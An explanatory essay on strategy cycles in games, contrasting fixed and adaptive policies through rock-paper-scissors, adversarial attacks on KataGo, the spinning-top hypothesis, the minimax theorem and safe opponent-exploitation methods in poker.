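# Fixed policies, adaptive opponents and the source of strategy cycles

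## What is a strategy cycle, and what makes a player fixed or adaptive?

A strategy cycle is a loop of strategies in which each one beats the next and the last beats the first. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so one can rank all the strategies from best to worst. One cannot rank the strategies in a cycle this way, because whichever one is placed first loses to another in the cycle.

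Strategy cycles also occur in games that people take seriously, such as Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go AI. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. Yet it played so strangely that amateurs could beat it. Amateurs in turn lose to KataGo, which beats professionals, so the three form a cycle.

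One hopeful lesson is that if strength is not a single scale, a side that is much weaker overall might still hold the one counter that works against a very powerful AI. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, said that follow-up work on KataGo "might superficially suggest" that humans will keep important cognitive advantages for some time, but thought the more important lesson was how little people understand the systems they build. The premise is not very controversial. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as one linear quantity, and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI to far outstrip people, agree that intelligence is no simple scalar in *Is “intelligence” a simple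 scalar quantity?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

But even if strength has many dimensions, one side can lead on every dimension that matters in a given fight. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that animal intelligence is not a single number either, yet humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

In a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, rock loses to paper every time because it cannot turn into anything else. KataGo was in a similar position, since Wang and colleagues assumed a victim that "follows a fixed policy", meaning a trained network that nobody updates while the attacker studies it. The opening post of *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a forum thread about a person who learned such an attack and used it on KataGo, remarked that a Go professional who fell for some trick "probably wouldn't fall for it twice".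 A commenter attributed the difference to memory, since people remember a loss or hear about it from others, while the AI keeps losing until someone retrains it. If that is right, cycles occur mostly among players that never change or change slowly, and should disappear among players that adapt during a contest.

### Rock-paper-scissors and its vocabulary

In each round, or throw, the winner gains one point and the loser loses one, while a tie is worth nothing to either player. When paper meets rock, for example, the player who chose paper gains a point and the other loses one. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

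A policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probability of each move, in every situation. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%". The second is also a mixed strategy, because it picks moves at random with set probabilities. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests learning algorithms with a collection of 43 programs, one of which plays this mixed strategy.

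The best response to a policy is whatever earns the most against it. Against the 20/20/60 program, rock wins 60% of throws and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.4 points per throw. Scissors breaks even and paper loses 0.4, so the best response is to play rock every time. But choosing the best response depends on guessing the opponent's policy correctly. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay by a hobbyist who wrote programs for the game, gives an example. The hobbyist had seen a chart showing that 35% of people open with rock, and so challenged a friend to a game. The friend had seen the same chart, expected paper, and played scissors.

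A player's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the value of the game when it faces the opponent best suited to beat it. The value is the average payoff that a player can guarantee with perfect play, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. The 20/20/60 program has an exploitability of 0.4 points per throw. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins a point every throw. A player who picks each throw with probability one third has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the exact figure for a Go program, since the game has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible states. But any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability, because the best-suited opponent must do at least as well.

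Finally, a repeated game is the same game played many times, and players can use what happened in earlier rounds. Lanctot and colleagues use matches of 1,000 throws, over which "always rock" should win about 400 points from the 20/20/60 program. Repetition also allows a new kind of player, such as the program in their collection that counts the opponent's throws and plays whatever beats the most frequent one.

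### Static and dynamic cycles

*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "cycle". A static cycle is a loop in a table of results between players that don't change, while a dynamic cycle happens over time, as players who respond to each other return to strategies they had abandoned.

Richter was interested in coevolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate strategies by playing them against one another. Each generation may beat the one before it, but generation 3 may not beat generation 1, even if it beats generation 2 and generation 2 beats generation 1. The scores can therefore look like steady progress while the population returns to the strategies it started with.

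A small tournament in the same paper shows that a static cycle can exist without threatening the top player. Five players each play one another once. Player 1 beats everybody and player 5 loses to everybody, while player 2 beats player 3, player 3 beats player 4 and player 4 beats player 2. This matters for the hopeful lesson about AI, because a cycle among some of a game's players does not mean that anyone can beat the strongest. In the next round, after the players have adjusted their strategies, player 1 is part of a cycle, beating player 5, who beats player 2, who beats player 1.

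A loop in a table like these may be just luck if it comes from a single round of results. Richter let chance decide a tunable share of the games, and more chance produced more triangles. (Lanctot and colleagues averaged 1,000 matches for each pair of programs, which largely removes the effect of luck.) Richter also found that the number of static triangles was almost unrelated to the players' scores or ratings. Static and dynamic cycling rose together on one measure, at least when chance played a small part, but showed no clear link on others. This result is modest, since it comes from a toy game with random outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat a count of static loops as evidence about dynamic ones.

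The distinction between static and dynamic cycles complicates the claim that adaptation removes cycles. Players that never change can form a static cycle but not a dynamic one. One program in the collection always plays whatever beats the opponent's previous throw. If two copies of it play each other, one opening with rock and the other with paper, they alternate wins in a sequence of six rounds that repeats until the match ends. Players that adapt quickly enough to escape a static cycle in the table might therefore form a dynamic one over time.

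### Never, between matches, or during a match

"Fixed" and "adaptive" are really about when a player can change, and three speeds are worth keeping apart.

A fixed policy, as the term is used here, stays the same whatever the opponent does, both within a match and between matches. The 20/20/60 program has one, and so does any single released version of KataGo. KataGo responds to its opponent's moves only through the position on the board. Given the same position and settings, it has the same odds of making each move, regardless of who the opponent is or how the last ten games went.

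Other players change between matches, usually because someone retrains or patches them. After the first attacks on KataGo, its developers trained it on the kinds of position the attackers had used. According to Scientific American, a newly trained attacker then beat the updated version 91% of the time. Adam Gleave's team at the research organisation FAR AI alternated between training KataGo against attackers and training attackers against KataGo for nine rounds, and the last attacker still won 81% of its games. These results show the weakness of changing only between matches. Each new version was fixed once play began, so the attacker could practise against it for as long as the researchers liked. Nine rounds is not many, though, and the results do not show that retraining can never work.

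The players that change fastest do so within a match, using their memory of the current opponent. The program that counts throws does this crudely. From here on, an adaptive player means one whose moves depend on what its current opponent has done so far. This definition doesn't specify how sharply the player changes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies opponents by whether they keep one strategy, drift slowly or switch drastically, and a player could do any of these within one match.

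A thought experiment from the forum thread suggests that a human player can be nearly fixed too, not just a machine. A commenter imagined a program that plays a Go professional, then travels back in time and plays the same professional again, millions of times. The professional never remembers the earlier games. The commenter thought the program might well find a blind spot, a type of position in which the professional reliably goes wrong. The professional can still think hard during each game but carries nothing over to the next, so an attacker with unlimited retries faces something close to a fixed policy.

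To adapt, a player has to do more than remember a loss. It also has to work out what caused the loss and have a better alternative. Another commenter pointed out that people can suffer the same manipulation many times without adapting, and gave abusive relationships as the extreme case.

### An adaptive rule is a fixed policy of a longer game

The distinction between fixed and adaptive players is less clear than it has seemed so far, and the answer to the question depends on why.

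Tit-for-tat is a famous strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy because this rule never changes, even though the moves it produces depend on the opponent. It is therefore reactive from round to round but follows a single rule, set before the first round, throughout the match.

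The same is true of every adaptive player, however sophisticated. If *h* is the history of play so far, the player has a rule *f* that turns *h* into odds for the next move. The player may count throws, predict the opponent or revise its predictions, but *f* already includes all of this. It also includes any rule for changing methods, such as switching after ten losses in a row.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, describe the strategies of a repeated game as "all mappings from past history to mixed strategies in the stage game", where the stage game is a single round. Most of these strategies, they add, "embody a learning rule of some sort". We can then ask which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, just as we can with single moves. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) similarly treats a repeated game as a meta-game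 in which each player chooses only once, picking the algorithm that will play all the rounds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, also use "meta-game" for a game whose moves are whole policies.

This larger game has an enormous number of possible rules. For a match of only two throws, a rule without randomness must name an opening throw and a reply to each of the nine possible first rounds. That gives 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, rules, and only nine of them ignore what happened in the first round. For three throws the number is 3<sup>91</sup>, or about 10<sup>43</sup>. Shoham and colleagues conclude that nobody can reasonably expect players to consider every rule. The rules that play each other in practice depend on which ones people happen to write or a training process happens to find.

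Once adaptive rules are themselves moves in a larger game, nothing in the definitions stops them from forming cycles of their own. A simple case is easy to build. Consider three players who all open with rock and afterwards look only at the opponent's last throw:

- The copier repeats that throw.
- The beater plays the throw that beats it.
- The yielder plays the throw that loses to it.

When the yielder meets the beater, both open with rock. The beater then plays paper to beat rock, and the yielder plays scissors, which loses to rock but beats paper. As this pattern repeats, the yielder wins every second throw and ties the others. The beater defeats the copier in the same way, and the copier defeats the yielder. The three players form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, but each responds to its opponent on every throw after the first.

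These players are very simple, and the loop is fragile. If they opened at random, the winner's advantage in points would average out to zero. A player with a longer memory would notice that it was losing every second throw and do something else. But that player would still follow a rule, though a longer one, and an opponent who knew the rule could look for the best response. The hobbyist's essay on rock-paper-scissors describes programs that search the opponent's history for repeated patterns. These programs easily beat players with habits, but someone who knows that a program is looking for patterns can beat it by working out what it must expect from the history and playing one step ahead.

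Lanctot and colleagues put their 43 programs into one payoff table and treat each program as a single move, whether it always plays rock or models its opponent. They write that in principle the repeated game is "purely non-transitive", so no strategy is better than another. But the programs' average scores differ widely, so we can't infer from this principle what happens among the players that people actually build.

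An adaptive rule is also a fixed policy of a longer game, so adaptive players are not exempt from cycles by definition. The claim about fixed players therefore has to be stated more exactly, as a claim about what happens as players remember more, predict better and revise faster. The question is whether cycles between their rules become rarer and the losers lose by less, or whether each improvement brings a new counter-strategy that a weaker opponent could find in time to use.

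## Why do fixed policies form cycles?

A fixed policy makes the same choices against every opponent, but in many games a choice that helps against one opponent hurts against another. A poker player who bluffs often will take money from people who fold easily and lose it to people who call. Someone who could tell these opponents apart would bluff only the ones who fold. A player with a fixed policy has to bluff both equally often, which some other policy can exploit, and that policy can be exploited in turn. This chain of counters can lead back to the first policy, forming a cycle.

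To find out how often cycles arise, researchers freeze a set of policies, play every pair against each other and look for loops in the results.

### Finding cycles in a table

Here is an invented example with four players. Each number is the percentage of games that the player in that row wins.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| **B** | 33 | – | 65 | 44 |
| **C** | 30 | 35 | – | 65 |
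| **D** | 27 | 56 | 35 | – |

Player A beats B, C and D. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so these three form a three-cycle, the only one among the four possible groups of three. If coin flips decided every result, a quarter of all groups would be cycles on average, so the number of cycles means little without knowing how many groups there were and how close the games were.

For a large table, a computer can count three-cycles with matrix multiplication. It writes 1 wherever the row player wins more than half the games and 0 everywhere else, then cubes the matrix. The diagonal of the result shows how many three-cycles each player belongs to, which here is zero for A and one for each of the others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) counted cycles this way in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They stopped at length three because searching for long cycles quickly becomes too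 slow.

A count gives a 51% win the same weight as a 99% win. Another method keeps the margins and splits each one into a part that fits a ranking and a part that doesn't. Subtracting 50 from every entry gives the margins, such as 17 points for A over B. Each player's rating is its average margin, including a zero for playing itself. The ratings are 15 for A, −2 for B, −5 for C and −8 for D. Based on these ratings, B should beat D by 6 points, but D beats B by 6, so the ratings are off by 12. They also underestimate B's margin over C and C's margin over D by 12 points each, while A's margins match exactly. So the table is a ranking plus a game of rock-paper-scissors among B, C and D, in which each win is worth 12 points. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits like this into a transitive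 part and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins and losses cancel out.

But a large cyclic part doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats both of the others 53% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 98% of the time. Player 1 is the strongest, and there is no cycle. Yet the average margins are 2, 15 and −17 points, so player 2 gets the highest rating and the split gives a cyclic part of 16 points. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) showed that Elo ratings, the system used in chess, can misrank players in the same way. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Elo also cannot represent a real cycle, because it gives each player a single number.

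### The disc game and self-play

Balduzzi and colleagues use a toy called the disc game to show what a purely cyclic game does to a learning program. Each policy is a point in a disc. When policy *v* = (*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>) meets policy *w* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>), the payoff to *v* is

*v*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>.

Policy *v*'s margin over policy *w* is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *v* to *w*. Each policy therefore beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. If rock, scissors and paper are on the rim of a disc of radius 1, at 0°, 120° and 240°, then rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each by sin 120°, or about 0.87 points. Policies closer to the centre win and lose by less,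 and the policy at the centre ties with all the others.

Now consider a program that learns by self-play, always training against its own latest version. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, works this way. In a transitive game the method is sound, because whatever improves a policy against one opponent improves it against all of them. In the disc game, suppose that each round of training moves the policy 30° clockwise along the rim:

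| Version | Score against previous version | Score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every version beats its predecessor by the same clear margin, but version 8 loses to version 1, and version 13 is identical to version 1. Training rewards only wins against the latest version, so nothing stops the program from unlearning how to beat older ones. Smaller updates delay the cycle but don't prevent it. With steps of 1° instead of 30°, new versions would beat version 1 for 179 rounds before starting to lose to it, so the developers would take longer to notice the problem.

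Real games are rarely this bad, since they also have a transitive part. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained an AlphaZero-style program on xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found three versions from the same run that formed a cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games. A 54% score over 100 games could easily be luck, so the cycle may not be real.

More recent evidence comes from Core War, a game in which two programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify these programs over many rounds, each producing a new champion. When new programs trained against up to ten past champions instead of only the previous one, the number of three-cycles fell by 77%.

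The Core War result shows that cycles can become rarer even when programs don't adapt any more during a battle. Each program was still a fixed piece of code, and the decline happened because training had covered more opponents. Even the programs that trained only against the latest champion got better over the rounds at beating human-written programs they had not faced before, although self-play still produced cycles.

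### Spinning tops

If real games mix skill with cycles, the cycles might matter more at some levels of skill than at others. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. There is little cycling at the lowest skill levels, more in the middle and little again at the highest. Beginners can play in many different styles that counter one another, while among experts the outcome depends mostly on skill.

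"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tests its claim on nine games: tic-tac-toe and a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on both 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. The board-game tests used about 1,000 search programs per game. Some looked further ahead than others, and some tried to lose, so that the sample included very weak strategies. The StarCraft II test used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game.

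To measure width, they found the mixture of policies that no policy in the table beats and put its policies into a first cluster. They then removed these policies and repeated the process on the rest. In the table of four players above, A would be alone in the first cluster, and B, C and D would share the second. A big cluster means that many policies of roughly equal strength counter one another. In all nine games the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at low and high skill, although on the 3×3 Go board no single program was best even among the strongest.

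Part of the bulge in the middle probably comes from how the researchers built the programs. Many programs searched a set number of moves ahead and played a random move if the search didn't reach the end of the game. But a fixed seed determined the random moves, so a program repeated the same "random" choices in every game. Two programs with the same search depth differed only in these choices, so which of them won was close to arbitrary but never changed. Fixed, arbitrary results between nearly equal programs will produce many cycles. If the programs had drawn new random moves for each game, those with equal depth would have won about half their games against each other, and many of the cycles would have disappeared.

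Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the AlphaStar agents. Each new agent was trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest look as if they were designed to lose. The shape of that table therefore reflects AlphaStar's training as well as StarCraft II itself.

The pattern also isn't universal. In Blotto, two players secretly divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. The clusters kept growing with skill, because a strong player has to mix over more ways of dividing the units. The results for a simplified form of poker were similar. This weakens the case that cycles generally fade at high skill, since Blotto is a common model of electoral competition and many conflicts involve dividing limited resources in secret.

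Even in Go, the strongest player in a table may be beatable when the table shows few cycles among the top players. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a table can always contain just part of a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the best move. Before Wang and colleagues trained their attacker, a table of Go programs that included KataGo would have shown it at or near the top with nothing to counter it, even though a counter existed that nobody had looked for.

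### Cycles between players that read each other

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that many games contain very long cycles. Their theorem concerns games in which the players can signal to each other through their moves. A game is *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. For any table of wins, draws and losses among 2<sup>*n*</sup> players (rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains strategies that produce exactly those results.

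The proof builds the strategies directly:

1. Give each strategy an identity number.
2. Have it spell out this number in binary with its opening moves, while it reads the opponent's number from theirs.
3. Have it look up the two numbers in the chosen table.
4. Have both players steer the game to the result listed there, with one of them losing on purpose if necessary.

If the chosen table is a single loop, the strategies form a cycle of length 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of bits each player can send before the game is decided. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send a message through the order in which they fill half of the board, and one of them can then resign. This allows at least 1,000 bits and a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. A single throw of rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the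 first move decides the game.

Each of these strategies bases its later moves on its opponent's early ones. They are therefore adaptive players, and they form a cycle much as the copier, the beater and the yielder do in rock-paper-scissors.

However, the strategies are not designed to win. They lose whenever the table specifies a loss, even if they could have won easily. Czarnecki and colleagues say that such strategies would be weak and that people are unlikely to play them. A player who used the opponent's opening to look for a winning reply would break the arrangement at once. The theorem shows that long cycles exist among players that respond to each other, but it gives no reason to expect them when the players respond well.

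### Chess players

People do try to win, and they learn as they play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, which first appeared in 2021, measured cycling using records of over one billion games from the online servers Lichess and FICS, both by counting three-cycles and by finding clusters. The results had the spinning-top shape, and players tended to have trouble raising their ratings where cycling was high.

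Each row in its table, though, represents all players whose ratings fall within a certain band, rather than an individual player or a frozen program. A three-cycle in this table means that, on average, one band does better than a second, the second does better than a third, and the third does better than the first. This doesn't tell us whether any three individual players form a cycle, and a cycle among three players might not show up in the averages.

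Some pairs of rating bands lacked games, so the study filled these entries with the results that the Elo formula predicts. Elo predictions alone never form cycles. Games are probably scarcest at very high and very low ratings. If so, the filled-in entries would make cycles look rarer at those levels, and part of the spinning-top shape would come from the method. Li and colleagues found the same shape in human xiangqi, using similar rating bands and filling gaps the same way. This concern is greater for their result because they had only a little over 10,000 games.

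Bertrand and colleagues used individual players instead. Their chess data covered 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players, and they kept only pairs who had met many times. They then fitted a disc game to the results, which gave each player a position on the disc. If the players surround the centre, they form a cycle, and if they all lie to one side of it, one can rank them. With pairs who had met more than 80 times, all the chess players lay to one side. Professional StarCraft II results were less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

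The chess result is weak evidence that adaptive players don't form cycles. These were strong players, among whom the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles anyway, and the method measured only the largest pattern in the results, so smaller loops could remain. The comparison with StarCraft II also suggests that the game itself matters, because professionals in both games study their opponents and adjust to them, yet the StarCraft II results were more cyclic. StarCraft II players cannot see everything their opponent is doing, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

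### What a table leaves out

An adaptive player can appear in a payoff table, as many of the rock-paper-scissors programs collected by Lanctot and colleagues do, but its entry depends on the length of the match. If the program that counts its opponent's throws opens at random, it is even with "always rock" over a single throw but wins almost every match of 1,000 throws. The two players would have different entries in a table for single throws and a table for 1,000-throw matches, and a cycle could appear in one table and not the other.

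Memory that lasts between matches causes more trouble. A player who loses the first 20 games to an unfamiliar trick and wins the next 80 appears in the table with an 80% win rate. This average hides the early weakness and the recovery, which are what one would want to know about an adaptive player. The win rate also depends on how many games the researchers counted.

Recent tournaments between language models have a related limit. *GENSTRAT* (2026) began with twelve models and later added three, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The full tournament had 40,412 matches across 50 games. Within a deal, each model could reason about the opponent's visible moves so far, but a single deal offers little evidence of how the opponent plays. A table of these results would mostly compare how the models play against unfamiliar opponents.

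A more direct test would run the same players through two tournaments, one where they can remember their opponents and one where they can't, and compare the number of cycles. None of these studies ran this test. Kumar and colleagues came closest, but they varied what their programs had trained against, not what the programs could learn during a battle.

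## How does a mixed strategy protect a player from being exploited?

Some fixed policies have no counter. A player who picks each throw in rock-paper-scissors with probability one third never changes policy, yet no opponent can expect to gain points against it, however long they study it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves has a fixed policy that no opponent can exploit.

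### The minimax theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob play a zero-sum game, and Ann has to announce her mixed strategy before Bob chooses his. She announces the probability of each move, but not the move she will draw. Bob then picks the strategy that gives her the lowest average payoff. If *x* is Ann's mixed strategy, *y* is Bob's and *u*(*x*, *y*) is Ann's average payoff, the most she can guarantee herself is max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*). If Bob has to announce first, Ann can get min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*).

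Going second looks like a big advantage. It would be one if the players had to announce single moves, since whoever announced first in rock-paper-scissors would always lose. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that with mixed strategies the advantage disappears:

max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*).

Both sides equal the value of the game. A pair of strategies that guarantees each player this value is a minimax equilibrium.

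One proof uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the single move that turned out best. Knowing Bob's odds can't hurt Ann, so the left side is no larger than the right. To show that it is no smaller, suppose Ann and Bob play many rounds and Ann announces her odds each time.

1. Bob always gives the best reply, so Ann's average payoff is at most the left side.
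2. Over the whole match, Bob's moves occur in certain proportions, which amount to a mixed strategy. Against those proportions, some single move of Ann's would have averaged at least the right side.
3. Ann chooses her odds with an algorithm that keeps her regret small, so her average is at most slightly below what that single move would have earned.
4. The left side is therefore at least the right side minus a small gap. The gap shrinks to zero as the match gets longer, so the two sides are equal.

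The proof needs an algorithm that can do step 3 against any opponent. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) describes one called Hedge, which plays a move more often the better that move has done so far. With *K* possible moves and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hedge's total regret after *T* rounds is at most √(2*T* ln *K*), so its regret per round falls towards zero.

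The theorem implies that no opponent, even one who knows the policy, can exploit an equilibrium player. No move earns the opponent more than the value on average, so no sequence of moves does either, however the opponent chooses it. The opponent can still get lucky. In a match of 1,000 throws against a player who throws at random, the final score has a standard deviation of about 26 points.

### An uneven game

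The right odds are not always equal. Suppose that a win with rock pays 2 points and any other win pays 1, and that the loser always loses as much as the winner gains. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, their average payoff is *p* − 2*s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and 2*r* − *p* against scissors. The game treats both players alike, so its value is zero, and a safe mix must keep all three payoffs at zero or above. That requires *p* ≥ 2*s*, *s* ≥ *r* and 2*r* ≥ *p*. Together these give 2*r* ≥ *p* ≥ 2*s* ≥ 2*r*, which is possible only if *p* = 2*r* = 2*s*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the mix is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors.

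The player throws rock less often than in the ordinary game, even though it is now worth more, because the opponent's rock is worth more too and the player needs extra paper to counter it. A player who kept throwing each move a third of the time would lose an average of 1/3 of a point per throw to someone who always threw rock. Uneven payoffs are also useful in experiments because equilibrium play no longer means throwing each move equally often. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-paper-scissors play*, chose payoffs that let them tell people who throw at random from people who play the equilibrium.

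The equilibrium mix only breaks even against a player who always throws rock, though. Half the time it throws paper and wins 1, a quarter of the time it throws scissors and loses 2, and otherwise it ties, for an average of 0. Always throwing paper would earn 1 point every round. The equilibrium player breaks even on average against every opponent, so it can't be part of a cycle, but it doesn't win tournaments either. In McCracken and Bowling's tournaments of 25 programs for the ordinary game, the one that threw at random came 20th.

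### Chess and Go

Some games have unbeatable policies that need no randomness. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so neither has anything to hide. In principle, one could label every final position as a win, loss or draw and work backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. A policy that always moves to the best available position would guarantee the value of the game. It might still lose with one colour if the other side can force a win from the start, but no opponent could outscore it over two games with colours swapped.

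Nobody has computed such a policy for either game, but we know that one exists. KataGo's defeats therefore cannot be due simply to its being fixed, because another fixed policy would not have lost those matches.

### The price of leaving equilibrium

A player who wants to win more than the game's value has to leave the safe mix and accept some risk. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose an opponent seems to throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then wins half the throws and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points. A player who throws paper with probability *w*, and otherwise picks among the three moves with equal odds, gains 0.25*w* per throw on average. If the opponent is setting a trap and switches to scissors, the player loses an average of *w* per throw.

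Let *q* be the chance of a trap. The shift pays if

0.25*w*(1 − *q*) > *wq*,

which means that *q* must be below 20%. The size of the shift cancels out. A cautious player who moves only a little weight to paper loses less in a trap, but needs to be just as sure that there isn't one.

The shift above takes weight equally from rock and scissors, but it is better to move weight only from scissors to paper. This keeps the full weight on rock, which beats the scissors that a trapper would throw. The player then stands to gain 0.5 points for every point at risk, so the shift raises the player's expected score as long as the chance of a trap is below one third.

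### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced restricted Nash response, a way to compute good compromises of this kind in large games. The player starts with a model of the opponent and a probability *p* that represents trust in the model. The player then solves a modified game in which a hidden chance event at the start of each hand forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise lets the opponent play freely. The solution is an ordinary equilibrium when *p* is 0 and the best response to the model when *p* is 1.

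No equally safe strategy earns more against the model than the solution does. When the opponent is free to choose, they exploit the player as much as possible, so the solution maximises *p* times the earnings against the model minus (1 − *p*) times the player's exploitability. A strategy that earned more against the model without being more exploitable would score higher, so it would have been the solution instead.

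For the opponent who favours rock, the method gives just three responses:

| Trust in the model (*p*) | Response | Gain per throw if the model is right | Worst-case loss per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each throw 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle response gets two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the risk.

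Johanson and colleagues found an even better trade-off in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. Their best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it, but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs tested. A restricted response, with exploitability limited to about 100, won 582 from A60 and lost at most 45 to any of the others. A near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60.

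In one experiment, an adaptive player chose among four restricted responses during a match, favouring those that had done well. Against two opponents that none of the responses had been designed for, it won more than a near-equilibrium program did. The same player did poorly against them when it chose among four best responses instead. To do well in this test, the player needed both the ability to adapt and responses that did not lose badly to opponents they weren't designed for.

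In Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the program checks each new strategy before playing it. It calculates how much the strategy could lose to the best-suited opponent and discards it if that loss exceeds a set budget. A mistaken opponent model can then reduce the program's winnings but can't push its worst-case average loss above the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, the program's strategy had an exploitability of 0.15, compared with 2.04 for a program that used the same opponent model but simply mixed a best response with the equilibrium. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses this kind of mixing to illustrate the trade-off in matching pennies, a game with only two moves, but the poker result suggests that it gives up a lot of safety unnecessarily in games with more decisions.

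### Risking only what the opponent gives away

Restricted responses limit the risk but don't remove it. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) worked out when a player can exploit an opponent and still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, say the pair had earlier conjectured that doing so was impossible.

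The method depends on gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies, so that the player earns more than the value without taking any risk. One version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a balance of zero.
2. Each round, find the best response to the current model of the opponent and calculate its exploitability.
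3. Play it if its exploitability is no larger than the balance. Otherwise, play the equilibrium.
4. After the round, add to the balance whatever the chosen strategy earned above the value against the opponent's move, or subtract the shortfall.

Poker players don't see what the opponent would have done with other cards, so step 4 assumes the opponent would have played them perfectly.

This method never lets a player exploit an opponent in plain rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium strategy is to throw each move a third of the time, and every throw earns zero on average against it, so even someone who always throws rock is playing a best response. The opponent therefore never gives a gift, the balance stays at zero and the player must keep to the equilibrium mix. If the rules let players forfeit a throw, an opponent who forfeited once would give away a point, and the player could then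 risk that point by throwing paper for a round.

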